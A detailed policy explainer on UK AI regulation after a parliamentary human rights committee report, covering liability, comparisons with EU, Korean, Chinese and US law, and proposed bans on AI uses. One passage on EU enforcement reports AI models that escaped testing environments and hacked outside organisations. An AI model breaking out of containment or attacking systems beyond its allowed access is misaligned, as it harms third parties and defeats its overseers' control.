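The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 provides some protection. A business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and many other exclusions in standard terms must be reasonable. Courts tend to hold commercial parties to their agreements when both had real bargaining power, so a large supermarket might struggle to escape the cap. A school or charity that had to accept a technology company's terms would have a better argument, but would have to make it in court.

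Hooper argued that deployers should not carry risks that someone else created and that they may not properly understand. She also said that insurers in the United States were asking regulators for permission to exclude widespread AI liabilities because they could not quantify them. If developers have no insurance and pass their risks to government customers, she said, the taxpayer may have to pay. She did not say how common this was in the UK or how often developers impose one-sided terms.

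These contracts have a reasonable defence, since a deployer chooses where to use a system and may use it carelessly or for a purpose the developer advised against. A developer that had to pay for every such mistake would charge more or refuse to sell. The Committee's objection is strongest where the fault was in the design and the deployer could not practically have found it.

The previous government had identified the same weakness. In 2024 it shared early findings from a review of liability in the AI supply chain, which Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation* describes. It said gaps in the law made it difficult to hold developers to account and might be exposing business users to risks they did not fully understand. It also thought this was discouraging businesses from adopting AI, so clearer liability could help the present government achieve its aim of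 economic growth.

### Proving who was at fault

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a patient who suffers harm because a doctor relied on an AI diagnosis. This could happen if the software reports as clear a scan that shows a tumour. If no contract covers the loss, the patient's main legal option is to sue for negligence.

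The patient sues the hospital, which clearly owes a duty of care. But doctors are not usually negligent if they acted as a responsible body of their colleagues would have. If the software had a good record and many hospitals relied on it, the doctor may have acted reasonably.

The patient then sues the developer and has to show what a careful developer would have done differently. This may be hard if the way the software works came from an automated process that its developers cannot fully explain, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. The developer might also argue that nobody could have predicted this mistake, or that the software was unsuitable for the type of scanner the hospital used. To test these arguments, the patient would need technical records and expert witnesses, which many patients could not afford.

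If nobody was negligent, the patient gets nothing from a negligence claim, even though the wrong diagnosis caused real harm. A claim under the Consumer Protection Act would not require proof of negligence, but the patient would first have to persuade the court that the software was a product. Missed diagnoses led to difficult lawsuits long before AI, but the software adds another possible defendant and a decision that perhaps no witness can explain.

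The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues guidance on how English law applies to new technology, considered these problems in a legal statement in July 2026. It concluded that the common law, which judges develop through their decisions, can generally cope. But according to the Law Gazette, the taskforce also said that "liability gaps" may emerge over proving causation when autonomous systems make decisions. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons suggested that courts might respond by developing presumptions about evidence. A court could, for example, presume that the software caused the harm unless the developer showed otherwise. That would help later claimants, but somebody would first have to pay for a case that got far enough to establish the rule.

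Other victims cannot even name a defendant. Lefley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that for over a year police had used a facial recognition algorithm that was 100 times more inaccurate for Black women than for white women, citing evidence the Home Office had just released (the transcript is uncorrected). A woman arrested after a false match may want to argue that the software discriminated against her, but according to Lefley, the police do not have to tell her that they used it. She might seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, but she would need to know what to challenge and be able to pay for the case. Lefley knew of only one judicial review about police facial recognition, despite the technology's wide use.

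### The government's defence

Narayan gave the fullest account of the government's position when he appeared before the Committee on 25 February 2026. He began by saying that legal responsibility does not depend on the technology, so an employer that discriminates is liable whether it used AI or linear regression, a much older statistical method. The department likewise said in written evidence that organisations deploying AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs".

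This has practical advantages. A victim does not have to prove that a product counts as AI, which would be difficult because AI has no agreed definition, and Parliament does not have to rewrite the law for each new kind of model. Ministers have also argued, in answers to written parliamentary questions, that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. A medical regulator will understand a diagnostic tool better than a general AI regulator might. Even Lefley, who criticised the gaps between regulators, accepted that regulators' knowledge of their field helps them identify its particular risks.

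Narayan also argued that the government can regulate better when it starts from a specific harm. He gave two examples. The government had decided to place a distinct criminal liability on model developers over the creation of child sexual abuse material. When it found that the Online Safety Act did not cover some AI chatbots, it sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring them within the rules. He said people who had already suffered harm could bring claims in contract or negligence, complain to the ICO, report online harm that Ofcom could take up, or use employment law.

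The Taskforce's statement supports much of this. According to Freshfields' summary, English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a wholly new liability regime. Pinsent Masons notes that the statement is not binding and that courts have decided few cases on the subject. The statement concerns private claims for unintended harm, so it does not settle whether the Human Rights Act or regulators' powers are adequate.

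Narayan's answer is convincing for a job applicant who knows that an employer's software rejected her, or for someone whose council has used a biased system, because both have a defendant and a recognised legal claim. The answer is weaker for the other rights that the Human Rights Act protects. When Chakrabarti pointed out that the Act does not bind most private companies, Narayan replied that equality law does, particularly in employment. But equality law would not normally help someone whose lawful posts a private platform's AI had wrongly removed. That person would mostly have to rely on the platform's own terms and complaints procedure.

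He and the Committee agree that most regulators act after release, but they disagree about whether voluntary testing by AISI is an adequate substitute for a power to stop a product. The chatbot example shows the disadvantage of waiting for specific harms to appear, since the government had to seek new powers after the products were already in use.

Members did not ask Narayan about liability caps or indemnities, and he described nothing that would stop a developer from using them. The remedies he listed also do not solve the problem of proof, because a patient may be entitled to sue both the hospital and the developer but be unable to show that either was careless.

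Lord Murray of Blidworth, a Conservative member, asked whether courts and regulators had the capacity to handle harm on the scale that AI might cause. Narayan worried that automation would help offenders faster than it helped those trying to stop them, and mentioned a new fund to improve regulators' AI skills. Murray then raised an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions that had produced discriminatory results when looking for possible benefit fraud. He said that campaign groups had brought the problem to the government's attention in 2024. Narayan replied that the public sector equality duty applied and that departments had to enforce their standards properly. But the department was already under that duty when campaign groups exposed the problem.

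Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, joined the hearing as a guest. She asked Narayan whether the government had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that her committee's predecessor had requested in 2023. He said he had not seen an analysis covering AI as a whole. He agreed that he could be confident about gaps within his own department's remit but could not speak for other sectors. He offered to contact those sectors' regulators and write to the Committee.

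## Is it true that no country regulates AI adequately?

When the Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report, its chair, Alex Sobel, said that "nowhere in the world, including the UK" has an approach to AI law and regulation that is "fit for purpose". Several countries have substantial AI laws, and the European Union's does much of what the Committee wants. But none of the main laws meets all of the Committee's demands, and the EU rules that matter most to job applicants and benefit claimants do not apply until December 2027.

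### Where the verdict appears

The claim that no country regulates AI adequately appears in Sobel's comment in the Joint Committee on Human Rights press release. TechRadar used it as the headline of an opinion piece the next day, *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. The report's summary and introduction do not repeat it. The closest they come is a warning that governments risk falling behind the technology, and the existing law they criticise is the UK's.

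The press release gives no evidence about other countries' laws. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had promised a comparison with other jurisdictions in its draft terms of reference, but the contents list of its report has no heading for one. The list shows about two pages on the international nature of the issue and another two on the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The claim that no country regulates AI adequately is therefore best read as Sobel's own judgement.

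Two witnesses from technology companies disagreed. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft told members that governments were active enough and that the bigger challenge was fragmentation, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Rob Sherman of Meta called the UK's strategy "a global model" in some respects. Both companies would have to obey any AI law the UK passed, so they have an interest in the answer.

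### A test of "fit for purpose"

Sobel did not define the phrase. The following test is a reconstruction from the demands in the press release, and the Committee has not applied it to any country. A law would pass if it did six things:

- cover the whole AI lifecycle, from design to later monitoring
- let a regulator act before a dangerous system is released
- ban the worst uses
- require organisations to disclose their use of AI
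- give people a remedy when AI harms them
- put one independent regulator in charge.

The table applies the test to the main AI laws as they stood in early December 2026. The last column covers only the three states' laws on frontier developers, which develop the most advanced models.

| Demand | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | China's rules | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
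| Whole lifecycle | Mostly, with a disputed exemption for research and testing | Partly; defence is exempt | Partly; mainly services open to the public | No; frontier developers only |
| Action before release | Partly; checks on high-risk systems start in December 2027 | No general approval | Yes, for many public chatbots | No; developers publish safety plans |
| Bans | Yes, nine practices | No list of banned uses | Some, mostly on content | No |
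| Disclosure | Yes, though some duties have yet to start | Yes, to users | Yes, including labels on AI content | To the public and officials, not to people affected by a decision |
| Remedies | Partly; compensation comes from other laws | Weak | Partly, through data protection law | Almost none for individuals |
| One independent regulator | No; the Commission and national authorities share the work | A lead ministry, not independent | A lead agency, not independent | No; each state has its own arrangements |

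### The EU AI Act

The EU's law is the closest to the Committee's proposals. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and *general-purpose models*, including large language models, according to their capabilities.

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans practices at the top level. High-risk systems come next, and their developers and deployers have the most duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act adds no duties for most other systems. Separately, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms that could spread through the EU.

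The rules start at different times:

- **February 2025:** the first eight bans.
- **August 2025:** duties for developers of general-purpose models.
- **August 2026:** most other rules, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models.
- **December 2026:** a ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.
- **December 2027:** rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment.
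- **August 2028:** rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The recruitment rules were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them by sixteen months. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the law at the end of June.

One reason for the delay was a lack of *harmonised standards*, the technical specifications that describe how to comply with the law. A company that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, did not appear until October 2026. Without an agreed way to measure bias, for example,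 a small recruitment firm has little to guide it in meeting its duty to control bias.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which is nearly the opposite of the Committee's worry about the UK.

If a supermarket rejects a woman because of biased recruitment software, her position is for now much the same in Paris as in London. She can use equality and data protection law against the supermarket, but the AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet require the software's maker to find the fault. The Act will eventually help prevent such cases, but it does not itself provide compensation, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

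EU law deals with physical injury better than UK law does. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software would therefore not have to argue that software is a product, as they might under the UK's 1987 Act. The directive does not cover discrimination.

### The first attempt to enforce the EU's rules

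Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The Commission can restrict a model's sale, have the model withdrawn, or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No UK regulator has comparable powers over models. The unit that carries out the evaluations had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

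The AI Office soon had cases to consider. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. Google later said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

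OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. These requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models.

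Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A European Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The companies may have a good defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act, because both incidents happened during testing.

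The Commission, for its part, can argue that the Act does not exempt everything before release, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that hacks a real company is plainly operating outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to escape.

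Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour by AI models, has argued that the Act can apply once a company starts using a system internally, even if the company never sells it. This reading would close part of the gap, since developers often use a new model themselves before releasing it. It would not clearly cover a model that is still only being tested.

The dispute matters for the proposal because the Committee wants duties to start at the design stage. If the exemption protects the companies, the most comprehensive AI law in the world would barely cover harm that a model causes before release. A UK bill could avoid the problem by stating which duties apply during development. The European Commission also describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, though it says a model's autonomy and ability to use tools can help decide whether it counts as a systemic risk.

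### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Choi, Ko and colleagues called it the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) calls it the first "fully implemented" law of this kind. Both descriptions can be right, because the EU passed its law first but is phasing it in.

The Act combines regulation with support for industry. According to the OECD (2026), parliament made it by merging 19 bills, and the support includes data infrastructure and help for small companies. Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, recruitment and lending. Companies that supply such systems must manage their risks and tell users in advance that a product relies on AI. They must also label the output of generative AI. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing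 power have additional safety duties.

The duties on AI businesses may not apply to an employer that only uses a recruitment product. The UK has almost the opposite problem, because the employer carries most of the responsibility and the supplier little.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly £15,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Jinbonet, a Korean digital rights group, criticised the weak penalties, the poor remedies for people affected by AI, and the exemption for defence and national security. In December 2025, the country's National Human Rights Commission also called for changes to the detailed rules. Korean campaign groups said in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations* that the law favoured industry and should do more to protect people.

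By contrast, *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the Act's definitions are so broad that they cover ordinary tools, and that the Act relies on burdensome reporting procedures rather than performance-based oversight. Both sets of critics could be right, since a law can create a lot of paperwork and still give a rejected job applicant no recourse.

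### China

Mulrenan (2026) notes in *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* that China has issued many policy documents on AI since 2017. China regulates AI through several sets of rules rather than a single AI Act. The first major set, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in 2022. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023 and rules on generative AI services that August. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

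China goes further than the EU in regulating AI before release. A company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must first carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, officials can hold up a launch, the kind of power that Baroness Chakrabarti could not find among the UK's regulators. The generative AI rules do not cover systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

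China also gives people some rights that resemble the Committee's proposals. Its Personal Information Protection Law lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and refuse decisions made only by automated means. If someone is harmed by the misuse of their personal data, the organisation responsible has to prove that it was not at fault.

But the same generative AI rules require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which enforces them, also censors the internet. A human rights committee could hardly call this system fit for purpose, since the power to stop a chatbot from insulting the government itself threatens freedom of expression. China's example shows why the Committee asks for a regulator that is independent as well as powerful.

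### California, New York and Illinois

The three American states' laws address a much narrower danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as an AI model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

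New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

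These laws apply directly to developers, as the Committee wants, and do so before many harms occur, but they rely mostly on publication and reporting. None creates a general system for approving new models, and none would help a prisoner placed in the wrong security category or a worker whose manager trusts a faulty score.

A fair assessment of these states would include their rules on AI in employment as well as their frontier laws. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell applicants and staff about its use. California regulates automated decisions in employment, and New York City requires independent bias audits of some recruitment tools. A rejected applicant in New York City may therefore learn more about the software than one in London or Paris. But protection depends on where the applicant lives and the kind of decision, so the American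 approach is patchy in much the same way that the Committee criticises in the UK.

### What the Framework Convention would add

The UK signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Other signatories include the EU and countries outside the Council, such as the United States, Canada and Japan.

The treaty requires governments to make activities throughout the AI lifecycle consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must adopt measures on equality, privacy, transparency and accountability, and make organisations identify and reduce risks. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have a way to complain and enough information to challenge its use or a decision based on it. Each country must also have effective and independent oversight and consider banning some uses. The treaty does not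 set fines or specify which uses to ban.

The Convention's duties are firmest for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government can either apply the Convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that achieve its purpose. This compromise does not settle the question Ravi Naik put to the Committee about human rights against private companies. The Convention also excludes national defence, lets governments exempt national security, and generally excludes research unless testing could interfere with human rights.

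The Convention comes into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. None had done so by September 2025, a year after it opened for signature. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office keeps the current list of ratifications. The UK had still not ratified the Convention when Rijo wrote in October 2026, so it does not bind the UK even if enough other countries have ratified it.

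Ratification alone would not help many people in the UK either. A treaty binds the government internationally, but UK courts do not normally enforce it until Parliament puts its terms into an Act. A job applicant could not sue a supermarket under the Convention, and it creates no court of its own. An AI Bill that gives the Convention full effect, as the Committee wants, would therefore matter more than ratification. The Bill would have to turn broad principles into duties that a named regulator or a court can enforce, and settle which of them apply to private companies.

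*Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), a summary of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's evidence to the inquiry, urged the UK to ratify the Convention quickly. It also called for a flexible law that covers public and private bodies without exempting whole sectors, which would go beyond the Convention's minimum.

### Three readings of the verdict

If Sobel meant that no country has a serious AI law, he was wrong. The EU has banned some AI practices and given itself powers to fine developers, and South Korea has a law in force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) also mentions a law in Vietnam and proposals in Canada and Brazil. Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) compares with the EU and Korean laws. The OECD's database of AI policies covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations,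 and a claim about "nowhere in the world" would strictly have to hold for every country among them.

Sobel's claim is much stronger if it means that existing laws are incomplete. None of the laws in the table meets all six demands. But that is partly because the demands come from the Committee's own plans, and a country could reasonably reject some of them. The demand for a single regulator is the most debatable. EU countries enforce data protection law through many separate authorities, and few people would call the law unfit for that reason alone. The lack of a remedy is a more serious failing, because it leaves people who have been harmed with no means of redress.

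Another possible criticism is that the laws are unproven. Nobody can yet say whether the EU's high-risk rules reduce discrimination in recruitment, because companies do not have to follow them until December 2027. The first cases about general-purpose models have not gone beyond requests for information, and South Korea's Act has been in force for less than a year. Sobel spoke of "current" approaches, so his verdict could be fair in 2026 but out of date by 2029.

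The report's view of the EU law fits the second and third readings better than the first. According to Rijo, the Committee says the EU Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for deciding the scope of due diligence duties, with changes to suit the UK. This praises one part of the Act, so it does not contradict Sobel. But the UK would be borrowing duties before anyone knows how well they work. If ministers waited for several years of results from the EU's recruitment rules, they could not introduce a bill until about 2030.

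## Which uses of AI would be banned?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the AI Bill to ban AI used for "subliminal techniques, emotional inference or inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data". Rijo, who quotes the recommendation, says the exact list would follow a public consultation. The recommendation does not mention live facial recognition, the most disputed use of AI in British policing, so it is unclear whether police could still legally use it to look for wanted people in crowds.

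The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release omits emotional inference from its shorter list and describes the other uses as "potential areas for action". The recommendation also covers some very powerful AI systems.

### Why ban a use instead of regulating it?

Most of the Convention rights that AI affects are *qualified*, meaning the state can sometimes interfere with them. An interference with privacy must have a clear basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be *proportionate*. To judge this last requirement, a UK court asks whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a less intrusive measure would be sufficient, and whether the benefit outweighs the effect on people's rights. A search for a murderer might pass this test when the same search for a shoplifter would fail. Safeguards such as a short watchlist can also affect whether a measure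 passes.

The Committee argues that some uses should be banned "because they are incompatible with human rights". A ban is easiest to defend when a use violates a right that allows no balancing, such as the right not to suffer inhuman or degrading treatment, or the freedom to hold private thoughts under Article 9. Covert manipulation arguably interferes with that freedom. Even where a right allows balancing, a use can fail the test in every case. Software that cannot do what its seller promises does not help to achieve any aim, and adding a human check or deleting the data sooner will not fix that.

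For other uses, a ban means that Parliament does the balancing once, in advance, and accepts that the ban will stop some uses a court would have allowed. The case for a ban is therefore weaker if acceptable examples of the use are common. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted such general rules. In *Animal Defenders International v UK* (2013), it narrowly upheld the UK's ban on political advertising on television and radio, partly because Parliament had considered the alternatives carefully.

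### Subliminal techniques

A subliminal message reaches people's senses without their noticing it, for example as an image that flashes on a screen for a few hundredths of a second. The technique owes much of its fame to James Vicary, an American market researcher who said in 1957 that hidden messages had increased a cinema's sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola, but later admitted inventing the results. Laboratory studies have found much smaller effects. In an experiment that Johan Karremans and colleagues published in 2006, flashing the name of an iced tea made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty.

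AI makes it easier for a shopping app to try thousands of combinations of wording, timing and layout on its customers and keep whatever sells most, even if nobody at the company knows why it works. Customers can see everything on the screen, so a ban that covered only subliminal techniques might not apply. The EU's ban also covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, but it applies only if a technique seriously distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

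According to Rijo, the Committee says UK law has no equivalent prohibitions, although the Communications Act 2003 does require Ofcom to keep subliminal techniques off television and radio. That rule is stricter than the EU's because it does not require proof of harm, and it could be a model for the AI Bill.

### Emotional inference

Emotion recognition software uses a person's face, voice or movements to estimate how they feel. Developers usually train it on recordings that people have labelled "happy" or "angry", so it learns to predict the label an observer would give, which can differ a lot from what the person felt. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on faces and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating.

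Suppose a supermarket asks job applicants to record video interviews and uses software to score their enthusiasm. An applicant who is autistic or has facial paralysis may get a low score however enthusiastic they are. A manager who reviews the score has no better way to measure enthusiasm, so human oversight does little to help. HireVue, an American recruitment software company, said in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces.

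Network Rail tested Amazon software that estimated passengers' age, sex and possible emotions using images from station cameras, according to documents that Big Brother Watch obtained and news outlets reported on in 2024.

The EU bans emotion inference only at work and in education, and allows it there for medical or safety reasons. The Committee's wording has no such limits, so it would also cover shops, stations and the police. This could conflict with the government's plans. The Home Office asked in its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) whether new rules for police should cover "inferential" technology, which draws conclusions about people's emotions or actions from their bodies and movements. One of its examples is software that alerts police when somebody repeatedly paces a known suicide hotspot. A ban without exceptions might stop police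 using this software if pacing counts as evidence of an emotion and not only of an action.

The TUC's draft AI bill has a narrower rule, which prohibits the "detrimental" use of emotion recognition. It would probably permit the suicide alert, but a worker might have to prove that the software had put them at a disadvantage.

### Profiling and predictive policing

Profiling means using data about people to judge them or predict what they will do. Banks profile customers to calculate credit scores, and supermarkets do it to choose offers for loyalty-card holders. The Committee would ban only the "inappropriate" use of profiling, presumably because a ban on all profiling would be unworkable.

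Predictive policing is the use most likely to be banned. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that 32 UK police forces had used tools that predict where crime will happen, and 11 had used tools that predict who will offend. Amnesty has since called for a ban on AI risk profiling, which it considers discriminatory, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). Open Rights Group says on its campaign page *End Pre-Crime* that predictive policing undermines the presumption of innocence because police act against people who have not committed a crime.

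There is less evidence about whether the tools work. In 2023 the American news organisation The Markup compared 23,631 predictions made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes that people later reported, and found that fewer than 100 matched. The comparison covered one product in one town, and that product predicted where crimes would happen, so the result is weak evidence about tools that score individuals.

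The EU prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime based *solely* on profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Durham Constabulary's HART tool, for example, used suspects' criminal records as well as their postcodes, so its developers could argue that it relied partly on objective facts. The ban also generally excludes predictions about places, which by Amnesty's count are the more common kind of predictive policing in Britain, so an EU-style law would generally not ban them.

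The Violence in Prisons Estimator, which predicts violence by individual prisoners, is a harder case. It sounds like profiling that the Committee might want to ban, but prisons have to protect prisoners from one another. If the tool were banned, staff would still need some way to judge who is dangerous.

### What does "inappropriate" mean?

The word "inappropriate" is even harder to interpret for biometric data, which people provide whenever they unlock a phone with their face. If it means use without consent, the ban would cover scanning crowds, but also taking fingerprints from people under arrest. If it means inaccurate use, the police could scan everyone once the software was good enough. If it means disproportionate use, the ban would add very little for public authorities, because the Human Rights Act already forbids them to interfere disproportionately with privacy. The ban would matter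 more for private companies, which the Act mostly does not bind.

The Home Office consultation lists factors that affect how far biometric technology intrudes on privacy, including the seriousness of the crime, whether the use is open or secret, and how many people it affects. These factors are useful for deciding individual cases, but a ban has to be clear enough for police officers and companies to know in advance what they may not do.

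Under the Data Protection Act 2018, biometric data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Software that estimates a young asylum seeker's age without establishing who they are might therefore fall outside the ban.

The case of Clearview AI, which copied photographs from social media to build a face-search service, shows what a precise ban could achieve. The company is still contesting a fine from the ICO. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company argues its technology does not monitor people's behaviour, and that an order to delete data could end its business. The argument about monitoring matters because UK data protection law can apply to a foreign company that monitors people in the UK. The EU's AI Act bans building facial recognition databases by copying images indiscriminately from the internet, whether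 or not this counts as monitoring.

### How the list compares with EU law

Article 5 of the EU AI Act contains the EU's bans. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The table compares the Committee's categories with the relevant parts of Article 5 and with the European Commission's non-binding guidance.

| Committee's category | What Article 5 bans | Main limits and exceptions | Commission's guidance |
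|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal techniques | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Must distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or be likely to | Lawful persuasion is allowed |
| Emotional inference | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses | Detecting a smile is allowed, but concluding that an employee is happy is not |
| Profiling: crime | Predicting individual offending solely from profiling or personality | Can support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime | Predictions about places are generally outside the ban |
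| Profiling: social scoring | Scoring people's behaviour or character, leading to unfair treatment | Treatment must be unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to where the data came from | Credit scoring from relevant financial data can be lawful |
| Biometric data: collection | Untargeted copying of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases | None listed | Collecting images of specific people is outside the ban |
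| Biometric data: sorting people | Deducing race, religion, politics, union membership or sexual orientation | Labelling lawfully acquired data, and some police uses | Labelling data to make a training set more balanced is allowed |
| Biometric data: live facial recognition | Police use in public places in real time | Some searches for victims, serious threats and suspects in listed serious crimes | Searching old footage is outside the ban |

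The EU settled its bans before working out the details. Shortly before the bans took effect on 2 February 2025, the Commission asked for concrete examples of systems that needed clarification, in a questionnaire published by ECNL (2025). The guidance came out two days after the bans took effect. The Committee's plan to consult on the list could spare British companies the same uncertainty, provided the consultation ends before the bans start.

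Article 5 also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or poverty, and has a new ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Committee's recommendation mentions neither. The second omission is surprising, since sexualised deepfakes are among the Committee's clearest examples of harm. In 2025 Parliament passed a separate offence of creating such images of adults, but it targets the person who makes the image.

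### How live facial recognition works

A camera films people as they walk past, and software finds each face and turns it into a set of numbers called a *template*. The software compares this with the templates of everyone on a watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score is above a threshold chosen by the police, an officer receives an alert, looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. The Home Office says the system deletes the image immediately when there is no match.

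Ten police forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition by December 2025. Police more often use retrospective facial recognition, which compares a picture from a crime scene with photographs of people they have arrested. They run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database. People often confuse the two uses, which have different error rates.

In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory, which sets the UK's measurement standards, tested the live facial recognition system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. With 10,000 people on the watchlist and the match threshold at 0.6, the system wrongly matched about one in 6,000 passers-by. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting. At lower thresholds, however, the system wrongly matched Black people more often, so changing the threshold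 can make the same software discriminatory.

The Met's results on the street have been better. It reported ten false alerts from more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. Eight of the ten involved Black people, which is worrying, though ten cases are too few to establish an error rate for any group. One false match can still be serious. In 2024 officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge after the system mistook him for someone else. He said they held him for almost half an hour and asked for his fingerprints.

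The retrospective system performed much worse. In the laboratory's tests, published in December 2025, it produced false matches at one setting in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (9.9% for Black women). These tests are probably the source of JUSTICE's figure of 100 times for Black women, so it should not be applied to live cameras.

### The Bridges judgment and what followed

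Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff while he was Christmas shopping and later while he was at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. It criticised the lack of bias checks and held that the force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The interference with privacy therefore lacked a sufficient basis in law, and the force's data protection assessment was inadequate for the same reason.

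But Bridges lost on proportionality. The court agreed that the effect on him was negligible, and it refused to multiply that effect by the number of other people scanned. The judgment therefore supports clearer rules much more than a ban.

A later case, *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), supports the Committee more. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using facial recognition to identify and arrest him. The court considered such use incompatible with the values of a democratic society. The ruling would support a ban on using facial recognition to track down peaceful protesters, but it did not condemn all police use of the technology.

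After Bridges, the College of Policing published national guidance on watchlists and locations. It says an officer of at least superintendent rank should normally authorise each use. The guidance addressed part of the court's criticism, but Parliament has still not passed a law specifically about the technology. The Home Office consultation says somebody in Croydon would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and detailed local policies to understand why police can scan faces on the high street.

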